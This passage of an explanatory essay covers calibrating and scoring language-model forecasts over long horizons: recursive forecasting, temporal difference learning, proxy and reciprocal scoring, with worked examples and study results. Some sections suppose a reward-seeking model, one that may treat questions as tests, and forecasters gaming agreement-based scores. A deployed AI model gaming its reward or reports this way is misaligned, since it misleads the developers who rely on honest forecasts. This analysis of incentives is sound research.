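If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years grows to 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their longer-range forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. The proliferation experts came closest to the constant-risk figure, and they were also the most accurate on nuclear questions. A model that is well calibrated at 90 days could also raise its probabilities too little when it extends its forecasts to ten years.

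### What is known about language models

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast at horizons of 7, 30 and 60 days. In the usual method, a model reads all the evidence and states its probabilities. In the paper's method, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines the judgments with a base rate. The usual method was more overconfident than the paper's method by 13.3 percentage points at 7 days and by 23.3 points at 60. It kept giving one answer a high probability even as the evidence became less direct. The paper tested off-the-shelf models, so its results show the overconfidence that training would have to correct, but not whether a correction learned at 7 days would hold at 60.

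Chandak and colleagues split their test questions for OpenForecaster by month and found that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025 for both the original and the trained models, though the trained models stayed ahead throughout. But every question came with news up to a month before its resolution date, so the August forecasts were not made further ahead than the May ones. The decline shows the effect of more time passing since a model's training data was collected, which is only part of the difficulty of a ten-year forecast.

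Performance also varies with the topic, and questions about 2040 cover different topics from questions about next month. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models from 2025, without access to news, the same 150 questions, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitical questions but only 52% of the sports questions. The calibration figures are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions, yet had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for Yes or No and a confidence, so the scoring may have treated some models' confidence in No as a probability of Yes.

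Some models forecast numerical data far ahead by predicting a short stretch, adding the prediction to the data and repeating. In experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all the models that worked this way were consistently overconfident at long range. The overconfidence fell steeply when each prediction covered a longer stretch. These were not language models, but a language model could make a similar mistake if it imagined the events of 2030 and then reasoned about 2035 as if those events had happened.

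The best evidence that models learn calibration as a general habit comes from tests that do not involve forecasting. After Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on news questions, its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Training on forecasts apparently taught the model something general about when it was likely to be wrong. But none of these tests requires a model to judge how a probability grows with time.

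Chandak and colleagues also gave the model questions with deadlines up to 2028. The outcomes were not yet known, so they checked only whether the model's answers were consistent with each other. A badly calibrated model can still give consistent answers. Their main text reports that two measures of inconsistency fell by 44% and 19%, but their detailed results show falls of 15% and 4%.

Developers could test whether calibration transfers to longer horizons without waiting years, by using a model trained only on old text. They might train it on documents from before 1990, teach it calibration on events of the early 1990s, and then score its forecasts for 2015. But a single modern preface to an old book could leak the answers, and people writing the questions today know which events turned out to matter. There is also less old text, so the model would probably be weaker than current ones and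 might fail in different ways.

### Why 500 questions can count as ten

Even a test with no leaks would face a statistical problem, because long-range outcomes are correlated. Nine of the 40 border questions in the study by Tetlock and colleagues resolved Yes at 25 years. Five of the nine concerned states that had emerged from the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, and three concerned Ethiopia. The nine changes therefore provided much less information than nine unrelated events would have.

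The loss can be calculated. Suppose a test has n questions, each outcome has variance v, and every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ. The variance of the average outcome is then

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent questions it would be v/n, so the n correlated questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this is 500/(1 + 499 × 0.1), or about 10.

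Suppose a model correctly gives all 500 events a 30% chance. If the outcomes were independent, the share that happened would typically be within about 2 percentage points of 30%. With a correlation of 0.1, the typical deviation is about 15 points. If 45% of the events happened, the developers couldn't tell whether the model was badly calibrated or the decade was unusual. Writing more questions would hardly help, because questions with correlation ρ are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, which is 10 here. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but even at 0.01 the 500 questions would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

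Shared shocks are less of a problem with short questions because developers can spread the questions over time. Ten years of 90-day questions cover about 40 separate periods, and a shock in one period often fades before the next. Ten-year questions written on the same day all cover the same decade. Staggering them by a year makes little difference, since neighbouring periods still overlap by nine years.

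Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of this shared luck, but a single event can still decide which one scores better. In 1997, the proliferation experts in Tetlock and colleagues' study gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. Nobody did, and the experts had the better Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions together, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of a nuclear war also doesn't show which group was right about the risk, because even if the chance had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

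Training is limited in the same way, because a developer who waited ten years for the answers to 500 questions would be rewarding the model largely for matching the events of that one decade.

### Which claims are extrapolations

Experiments on language models suggest that calibration learned from resolved questions carries over to new questions a few weeks or months ahead, and partly to tests of factual and academic knowledge. The human records support only a narrow claim about longer periods, that people can stay roughly calibrated for 25 years on a few slowly changing matters. Practice on questions that resolve soon may not be enough, since PredictionBook's most experienced users still expected too many events to happen when they forecast more than a year ahead.

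We would be extrapolating from these results if we claimed that a model trained on 90-day questions will be calibrated on ten-year questions. Chen and colleagues measured the trend in overconfidence only up to 60 days, so claiming that it will keep growing at longer horizons is also an extrapolation.

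## Can a model's later forecasts stand in for the outcome?

A developer who asks a model in 2026 about an event in 2036 can ask again in 2027, when more evidence is available. The developer could then score the 2026 forecast against the 2027 one, the 2027 forecast against the 2028 one, and so on, scoring only the last forecast against the outcome. Each forecast would get its score within a year, although the question takes ten years to resolve.

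Arun proposed this method in April 2026, calling it recursive forecasting and using the fictional Requiem and its election as the example. On August 7, the developers ask Requiem what it will forecast on September 7 about what it will forecast on October 7 about the election. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7, and score the August answer by its distance from the new one. On October 7, they ask who will win and score the September answer in the same way. After the election, they score the October answer against the result. If each answer is a probability that a particular candidate wins, the nested wording only specifies which later number the developers will score that answer against.

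### Why the next forecast can replace the outcome

Let q be the August report and F the September forecast, which nobody knows yet in August. The expected squared error of the August report is

E[(q − F)²] = (q − E[F])² + Var(F),

where E[F] is the average of the possible September forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, and Var(F) measures how widely they spread. The August report affects only the first term, so the best report is E[F].

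For the method to work, E[F] must equal the probability that the candidate wins, given what the model knows in August. Suppose the candidate has a 60% chance of doing well in a debate before September 7, and then an 80% chance of winning if it goes well or a 30% chance if it goes badly. An honest forecaster will report 80% or 30% in September, so the average September forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. The August probability of winning is also 60%, because the candidate can win after a good debate (48%) or after a bad one (12%). Measured against the September forecast, reporting 60% in August gives an expected squared error of 0.06, and reporting 70% gives 0.07.

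In general, let Y be 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, let I be the information available in August, and let J be the information available in September. An honest September forecast is E[Y | J], and the law of iterated expectations states that

E[ E[Y | J] | I ] = E[Y | I],

as long as J includes everything in I. This condition can fail in practice. If the August model finds an obscure document that raises its forecast from 30% to 60%, but the September model never finds it, the August model will score best by reporting something close to 30%. Training would teach it to ignore good evidence that its successors are likely to miss. Developers could reduce this problem by giving each model the evidence that earlier ones found.

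### A model that works only for quick rewards

The proof also requires the September forecast to be honest, which depends on the model's goals. Arun assumes a "myopic fitness-seeker", a model that tries to get high rewards, but only those it receives soon after answering. November's result gives such a model no direct incentive in August.

Scoring each month's forecast against the next month's gives even the earliest model an indirect incentive to report its honest probability. The October model is rewarded on the election result, so it does best by reporting honestly. Because the October forecast should then be honest, the September model also does best by reporting honestly, and the same reasoning applies to August. If the August model can predict a mistake in the September forecast, the September model should avoid that mistake, provided it can detect it too.

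Because this argument depends on what the model expects, Arun suggests explaining the arrangement to it. He thinks the model might then forecast well even before any training on chains. The explanation won't help if the model doesn't expect the developers to follow through, perhaps because it thinks the question is a test. The method also won't help with a model that is motivated by something other than reward, such as the user's approval. It requires developers to keep control of the final reward, and it works best when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

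### Temporal difference learning

Developers can also use the chain to train a model that isn't yet a good forecaster. This is a form of temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton set out in 1988. It improves each estimate by moving it towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the current estimate, r is any reward that arrives between the two situations, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the step size. In Arun's example, V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast, r is 0 and γ is 1. If the August forecast is 60%, the September forecast is 80% and α is 0.1, training moves the August forecast to 62%.

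Developers often set γ slightly below 1 in other applications, but here that would make every forecast too low. With γ at 0.9, a chain of ten links would turn a correct forecast of 60% into about 21%.

The next forecast is usually a less noisy target than the outcome. In the debate example, the variance as of August is 0.24 for the outcome but only 0.06 for the September forecast. But errors in the September forecast become errors in the target. Xu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between variance and bias when developers replace outcomes with market prices.

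With enough questions, developers might not have to wait for a whole chain to finish. Suppose they write questions with deadlines one to ten years away. After a year, they can train the model's one-year forecasts on outcomes. The improved model then makes new forecasts for the two-year questions, which have a year left, and developers use these as targets for its original two-year forecasts. Once its two-year forecasts have improved, the model makes new forecasts for the three-year questions, which have two years left, and these become targets for its original three-year forecasts. Developers can repeat this up to the ten-year questions.

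This would give a training signal for ten-year forecasts after one year, but each stage relies on the one before. It also assumes that what the model learned from one set of questions, such as forecasting 2028 from 2026, applies to the next, such as forecasting 2029 from 2027. Because all the evidence comes from one year of news, an unusual year could distort every stage.

### Why the last link needs the outcome

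If each forecast is scored only against the model's next forecast, and never against the actual outcome, a model that always forecasts 50% for every event gets a perfect score because its forecasts always match.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove more generally, in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated exactly when it remains a martingale after the outcome (1 or 0) is added at the end. In a martingale, the expected next value, given all the values so far, always equals the current one. The constant 50% forecasts meet this condition at every step before the last. If only 30% of the events happen, they fail it at the last step, where the average change from forecast to outcome is −20 percentage points.

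Training would then lower the last forecast to 30%, which would create a 20-point error in the forecast before it. If the model learned each forecast separately, the correction would reach only one earlier forecast per round of training. A language model may generalize the correction to earlier forecasts more quickly, but it could also generalize it to questions where 50% was right.

### Small biases add up

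Suppose the right forecast is 60%, but at each link in a chain of five, the model's forecast is 2 percentage points above the expected value of the next one. The last forecast is then 62%, the one before it is 64%, and the first is 70%, which is 10 points too high.

Each bias is hard to detect on its own because it increases the expected squared error by only 0.0004. To measure the last forecast's average error with a standard error of 0.01, half the size of the bias, developers would need the outcomes of about 2,400 independent questions. They could detect the first forecast's bias of 0.10 just as clearly by comparing that forecast directly with the outcomes of about 100 questions, but they would have to wait for those outcomes.

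Arun points out that some errors enter only once. If the model has too little information about elections, for example, its final forecast will be poor, but a longer chain does not increase that error. Errors compound only when the model adds them again at each link.

In Arun's example of such an error, the model has a slight preference for high forecasts as well as a desire for reward. Let m be the next forecast it expects, and suppose it maximizes its expected reward plus bq, where b is the strength of the preference. Under the Brier score, it maximizes −(q − m)² + bq, and its best report is

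q = m + b/2.

Every link adds the same amount, so the bias grows linearly. If b is 0.04, each link adds 0.02, as in the example above. Under the log score, setting the derivative to zero gives

q = m + bq(1 − q).

When q is small, this is roughly q = m/(1 − b). Each link then multiplies the forecast by about the same factor, so the bias grows exponentially until the forecast approaches 1.

For the same b, the log score allows less bias than the Brier score, even though bias can grow exponentially under the log score. Each link adds bq(1 − q), which is at most b/4, half of what the Brier score allows. With b at 0.04, five links raise a 60% forecast to about 65% under the log score and 70% under the Brier score. They raise a 1% forecast to about 1.2% under the log score and 11% under the Brier score. In practice, the preference might not be equally strong relative to both scores.

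Training should reduce this kind of bias, because each biased forecast turns out to be too high when the next one arrives. A longer chain lets the bias grow larger, but also gives training more chances to correct it. Arun expects the correction to be quick, although how far it goes depends on how strong the bias is and how efficient the training is. A bias that affects every forecast equally is harder to correct. If all five forecasts are 62%, for example, only the last link in the chain shows an error.

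### Getting some answers early

Developers can make the chain depend less on its last link by finding related questions that resolve sooner. In the talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick gives the example of whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years. A short-term proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years.

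Tereick judges a proxy by two probabilities. Its sensitivity is the chance that the short-term event happens if the long-term event will happen. Its specificity is the chance that the short-term event doesn't happen if the long-term event won't. A perfect proxy would score 1 on both, but it is easy to raise one by sacrificing the other. For example, if the long-term question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities within 50 years, asking whether it will have them within five would give near-perfect specificity, but the short-term answer could easily be No even if the long-term answer is Yes.

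Tereick suggests that experts on the subject write the proxies, because they know which developments are possible, and that skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. Let S be the short-term event and L the long-term one. The forecasters estimate the chance of S, the chance of L if S happens, and the chance of L if it doesn't. If these are 40%, 50% and 20%, the chance of L is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%.

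The proxy then has a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 71%. Learning whether S happened would reduce the expected Brier score for L from 0.218 to 0.196, so it would remove about a tenth of the uncertainty.

The answer to S can be used to score only the first of the three estimates. A forecaster who says that L has a 90% chance if S happens gets the same score as one who says 50%. To reward the other two estimates, Tereick suggests comparing them with those of other forecasters.

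A proxy can also mislead when the question is about the effect of a policy. Medical researchers face this problem when they use the amount of virus in a patient's blood to judge whether an AIDS treatment will prevent deaths. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) states the usual condition, that knowing the treatment doesn't improve a prediction of the long-term outcome once the short-term measurements are known. A drug that reduced the virus but damaged the heart would violate this condition. Measuring more short-term effects makes it easier to satisfy.

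Questions with deadlines need no separate proxy, because each year without the event is already part of the answer. A forecaster can give a probability for each year in which the event might first happen. If it happens in 2034, the log score splits into two parts:

log P(2034) = log P(not before 2030) + log P(2034, given not before 2030).

Developers can award the first part of the score in 2030. If the forecaster gave the event a 5% chance each year from 2027 and it hasn't happened by then, the score for the first three years is 3 × log 0.95, or −0.15. Developers also avoid the bias from Yes answers arriving earlier than No answers if they score each year's forecast when that year ends, whether or not the event happened. But success in the early years doesn't show that the forecaster is right about the later ones.

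The chain also works for questions that can resolve early. If the event happens this year, the target for today's forecast is 1; otherwise, the target is next year's forecast. Suppose the event has a 5% chance of happening this year, and next year's forecast will be 20% if it hasn't happened by then. Today's forecast should be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%.

When some questions resolve early, a model that always forecasts 50% no longer gets a perfect score, because some of its targets are 1. A model that always forecasts 100% still gets a perfect score until the deadline, because its target is 1 if the event happens and its own next forecast, also 100%, if it doesn't. Early answers therefore help, but training still requires the final No when an event hasn't happened by the deadline.

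### Do models revise their forecasts sensibly?

Later forecasts are useful as targets only if they are better informed, and current models' forecasts improve when they can search for news. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several dates, using an archive that showed only the news available at each date. With research tools, the average Brier score, which here adds up the errors over all possible answers, fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, the scores barely changed. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that accuracy rose from about 62–65% early in a question's life to 77–80% on the day before it resolved.

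Market prices were still better targets in *Forecast-Dojo*, scoring 0.498 compared with 0.546 for the best model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) also found that models took in new information more slowly than markets as resolution approached.

The proof requires the later forecaster to know everything the earlier one knew, and memory might help with that. Ye, Wang and colleagues let the models carry a notebook of their beliefs and evidence from one date to the next. The notebook improved the Brier scores of only six of the 12 models, though it lowered the cost of research by a median of 24%.

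Some revisions correct a misunderstanding of the question. In an example from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a trained model gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had already found a daily high of $189.33. It eventually lowered its forecast to 45% after applying the rule that only prices after the market's creation counted. This revision happened within one research session, but a later model that read the rules more accurately could correct an earlier model's forecast in the same way.

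Upward and downward revisions should also cancel out on average. In the debate example, the forecast has a 60% chance of rising by 20 points and a 40% chance of falling by 30, so the expected change is zero. If the expected change were positive, the model should raise its forecast now. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a test by the economist William Nordhaus that checks whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The test doesn't require outcomes, so developers could use it on ten-year forecasts after a few rounds of revision. Failing it would reveal a problem, but passing it wouldn't show that the forecasts are informative, because the constant 50% forecasts would also pass.

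Language models often fail a similar test while reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate the confidence expressed at each step of a model's reasoning, then measured how well the current confidence predicted the next change. The slope of that relationship should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic, including all 18 on forecasting. The average slope for forecasting was 0.037, so a forecast of 90% would gain about three points more per step than a forecast of 10%. Models with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores. These models were reasoning without new evidence, so the results may differ when a model revises its forecast after a year of news. If the same drift occurred, training on later forecasts would make the model's earlier forecasts too extreme.

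Evidence on how models respond to news is mixed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared small models with the Metaculus crowd on 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models reacted too little. When they gave a probability before and after the news, the best one matched the direction of the crowd's change only 35% of the time. When they were asked whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same, the best one matched it 49% of the time. Adding all the earlier news usually made the larger models worse.

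The method may explain part of this failure. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change from 60% to 63%, and the crowd may have responded to news that the models did not see. The largest model had only eight billion parameters. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study by Imran and colleagues in which larger models followed the rules of probability more closely when revising beliefs, so current frontier models may do better.

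Models can also overreact. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that forecast the next values in a series of numbers. When the model revised a forecast upward, the new forecast tended to be too high, especially in series where changes faded quickly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that when a model directly estimated how strongly evidence favoured Yes over No, its estimates were exaggerated and often in the wrong direction.

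A model that reacts too much to news creates noisy targets, while one that hardly reacts creates targets so easy to predict that an earlier forecast can score well without anticipating any news. Only the outcome would penalize this second error, as its effect passes back through the chain of forecasts.

### Trials so far

Nobody appears to have published results from training a language model on a chain of its own forecasts over time. Arun's post reports no experiment. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) had already suggested using a model's later forecasts as labels for its earlier ones, including on vague questions such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. It warned that inaccurate later forecasts would make poor labels, but did not train a model this way.

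The closest experiment used robots. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, trained small networks to predict, at each moment, whether a robot would complete its task. If f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_T are the predictions during one attempt, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the training minimized

(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + … + (f_T − y)².

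In each term, training adjusted only the earlier prediction. The later one came from a copy of the network that the researchers held fixed between occasional updates. Otherwise, the network could reduce its error by moving its later predictions towards its earlier ones.

The researchers compared the chain with training every prediction directly on the outcome. On tasks the networks had not seen in training, the chain gave better Brier scores in 15 of 17 comparisons. In one set of tests on a real robot arm, the score improved from 0.344 to 0.192. But the direct method used the log score and the chain used squared error, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also knew whether every training attempt had succeeded, so the experiment supports using later predictions to reduce noise but did not test whether they can replace outcomes that are still years away.

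*TDRM* (2025) used temporal difference learning with language models, but its estimates came at successive steps of reasoning about a single problem, so no new events occurred between them.

Another system learned from later forecasts without changing the model's weights. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent called Milkyway return to the same question on several days before it resolved. A language model compared Milkyway's earlier and later attempts and wrote short notes to guide the next one, such as which sources to check or when to stay uncertain. On a question about migration to the Chinese province of Hebei, the correct answer was 4.48, but Milkyway first answered 35.20 because it used the wrong statistic. A note to look for the right one was then added, and Milkyway's last three answers were between 5.23 and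 5.46. A version without the notes ended at 27.18.

On 35 questions that resolved on the same day, Milkyway's score rose by 14.0 points between four days and one day before resolution, compared with 0.9 points without any memory and 6.0 with unstructured notes. On 28 questions that resolved the next day, Milkyway gained 16.9 points, compared with 7.8 for each of the alternatives. Comparing forecasts can therefore usefully reveal mistakes before the outcome is known, at least over a few days. But the notes improved only later forecasts of the same question and did not train the model to make a better first forecast, which a developer asking about 2036 needs.

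## Can forecasters be scored against one another?

Scoring a model against its own later forecasts means waiting for those forecasts and eventually for the outcome. Scoring it against other forecasters avoids the wait, since they can answer the same question on the same day, even if that question never resolves. But a forecaster rewarded for matching others' answers may do better by guessing those answers than by reporting what the evidence supports.

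### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people for giving the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, in which two players saw the same image and earned a reward if their labels matched. To make collusion harder, the game banned certain words and paired players at random for each image. It was a cheap way to label large numbers of images.

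Suppose a player recognizes the animal in an image as an Iberian lynx. If the player thinks 80% of people would write "lynx" and 5% would write "Iberian lynx", the vaguer label is 16 times as likely to match, so the player does best by leaving out what few others know. Lehmann, who gives this example, cites a proof by Waggoner and Chen that output agreement can at best bring out common knowledge, meaning what all the players know and know that the others know too. People who wrongly assume that everyone sees what they see may still answer honestly.

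Probability forecasts have the same problem. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two forecasters, here called Dana and Eli, each flip it once in private and then forecast the next public flip. If Dana sees heads, there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads, so the chance of heads on the public flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If she sees tails, it is 32%.

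Now suppose Dana's penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and Eli's. If she saw heads, there is a 68% chance that Eli did too. An honest Eli would report 68% after heads and 32% after tails, so Dana expects his report to average 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or about 56%. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 56%, although she believes the probability is 68%.

Eli can reason the same way, which gives Dana a reason to move even closer to 50%. Each further round of this reasoning shrinks the remaining distance to 50% to 36% of its previous size, until both report 50% whatever they saw. This is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing their report alone, but the reports contain no information about what they saw. Both reporting 99% for every flip is also an equilibrium.

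### Scoring against the crowd

A proxy scoring rule replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, often one calculated from many people's forecasts. If t is that estimate and q is the forecaster's reported probability, the Brier penalty is (q − t)². Witkowski and colleagues proved that forecasters can expect their best score from reporting their true beliefs exactly when the estimate is unbiased. For events with a true probability of 70%, for example, t must average 70%, though it can be too high on some questions and too low on others. The outcome also meets this condition, since it is 1 for 70% of such events and 0 for the rest.

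The crowd's average often fails it. If 1,000 people each flip the coin that favours heads, about 800 will honestly report 68% and 200 will report 32%. Their average is 61%, well below the true 80%. If the coin favours tails, the average is 39%. Having seen heads, Dana expects the crowd's average to be 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 56%, so scoring her against a large crowd gives her the same incentive as scoring her against Eli alone. The median is only slightly better, because it will be either 68% or 32%, which makes her best report 61%.

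The crowd's average is too cautious because each person has seen only one flip. Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by *extremizing* the average m, which moves it away from 50%:

t = m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α).

When α is about 3.2, an average of 61% becomes 80% and an average of 39% becomes 20%. Dana's best report is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which is what she believes.

The right α depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If everyone had watched the same flip, their 68% would already be correct, and extremizing would make it too high. Witkowski and colleagues used α = 2, which had worked best in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, where the outcomes were known. A developer asking about 2040 would have to assume that an α chosen on short-term questions also suits long-term ones.

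Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any estimate made from a crowd's forecasts will be slightly biased, though forecasters could exploit the bias only if they knew its direction. They add that dishonest equilibria are possible again when the forecasters being paid also supply the crowd's forecasts.

Their own test used proxy scores for a different purpose, to find good forecasters. They compared pairs of people who had answered at least 60 of the same questions in the Good Judgment Project. With 30 questions, they estimated that scores based on outcomes identified the better forecaster 82% of the time, and scores based on the extremized average 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores did slightly better, probably because a single outcome depends more on luck than a crowd's estimate does. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* also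 found, in a study of 894 people, that scores based on other participants measured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 signs of forecasting skill and ranked this kind of score second, after past accuracy.

The method can also rank language models. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) scored each model's forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did. The results depended heavily on how the forecasts were combined. Simple means and medians could do poorly, while averaging the logarithms of the odds and then extremizing the result worked consistently.

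Witkowski and colleagues, like Hege and Kutyniok, applied proxy scores to existing forecasts. Their results show that good forecasts tend to be close to a well-made aggregate. The forecasters had no reason to aim for that aggregate, but training a model on proxy scores would reward it for doing so.

### Two panels that predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records and splitting them into two separate teams. Each person's reward depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to work skillfully and conscientiously will do the same, because that is the best way to predict its median.

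Karger and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, including the low-effort answer of 0.

Now suppose Anna always does the modelling. Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does, though they may not know who, and they expect everyone who does the modelling to reach the same answer. Only that answer can win the prize, so they do the modelling too.

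This argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize, which lets Anna alone make every lazy answer lose. She couldn't do this under the median rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice. If she is one of 12 people on a team and the other 11 answer 100 million, the team's median is 100 million whatever she answers. For the argument to work under that rule, good faith would have to be common on both teams, and each team would have to expect it of the other.

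Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If w is the weight a forecaster puts on being close to the truth and v is the weight on being close to the others' average, the best report is

(w × best estimate of the truth + v × expected average of the others) / (w + v).

The model assumes that forecasters initially consider every value equally likely. Each forecaster's own evidence is then the best guide both to the truth and to what others will say, so forecasters report it honestly. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

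But forecasters usually share a starting point, as Dana and Eli do in both knowing that the two kinds of coin are equally likely. If everyone in a large group flips the coin and gives the truth and the prize equal weight, those who see heads report 61% in equilibrium. If they give the prize four times as much weight as the truth, they report 55%. A larger prize may therefore pay for more research but make people report less of what they find.

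Karger and colleagues reply to four objections. The first is that forecasters who expect the other team to be biased will copy that bias. They answer that people with proven records have been well calibrated on many topics, so expecting them to be biased is a poor strategy.

Another concern is that forecasters will ignore private information, such as an untranslated article in an uncommon language. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But only about five are likely to find it on their own, so the team's median will hardly move unless they persuade many of their teammates.

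To discourage laziness, they would choose people who value their reputations, require visible contributions to team discussions, and have outside judges rate the written reasoning. To prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers, they would keep membership anonymous, monitor how forecasters reason, and use more than two teams or compare each person with randomly chosen members of other teams. Most of these safeguards add incentives beyond the score by relying on people's reputations or on someone watching them.

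### Does it work on questions with known answers?

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online took part. For each quantity, they gave a central estimate with a 50% chance of being too low, and four other values showing the range of likely outcomes.

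The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, they promised $100 each to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the second, they promised the same to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, unscored group, they drew the five winners at random. The table shows how far each group's median error was above or below the unscored group's average, in units of the unscored group's standard deviation, so lower is better.

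| Scored against | People | Error of central estimate | Error of all five values | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Outcomes (Brier) | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecaster panel (reciprocal) | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Outcomes (the superforecasters themselves) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central estimates, the reciprocal-scoring and Brier-scoring groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the unscored group. On all five values, the Brier-scoring group did somewhat better than the reciprocal-scoring group (p = 0.03).

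Neither measure tests calibration. The second adds up the squared distance of each of the five values from the outcome, which penalizes people for expressing uncertainty. In an example from Karger and colleagues, someone gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a temperature that turns out to be 75. The squared distances add up to 1,125. If the person had answered 80 five times, the total would have been 125. The Brier group's advantage on this measure could therefore come from giving narrower ranges, even if those ranges were overconfident.

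Lehmann objects that the experiment didn't test the mechanism that Karger and colleagues proposed, in which forecasters predict one another's forecasts. Participants instead predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored on the actual outcomes. The researchers didn't tell participants how they scored the panel, but participants could reasonably assume that its forecasts would be much closer to the truth than their own, so trying to be right was a good way to predict them.

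In the coin example, if Dana's score depends on the median of a large panel that always reports honestly, her best report after seeing heads is 61%, which is too cautious but still reveals what she saw. If the panel's score also depends on Dana's group, each side has a reason to move towards 50%, and their reports can lose that information entirely. Lehmann also suggests that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding than the participants in this experiment, and that experts might withhold what they expect others not to know.

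In their second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams predict each other's forecasts. Each team had a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate. The researchers asked them to assume the government adopted each policy immediately. Otherwise, forecasters might have expected more deaths with a mandate simply because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

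The two teams' medians were fairly similar, and both showed large differences between policies. But these counterfactual questions never resolve, and similar answers are weak evidence of accuracy when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing.

Lehmann describes two other experiments. In one, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tested proxy scoring on low-probability events. People who received proxy scores made significantly more accurate forecasts than people who received no score, and were about as accurate as people who received Brier scores. This is encouraging because many catastrophic risks are also low-probability events, but the experiment could only use events whose forecasts the researchers could check.

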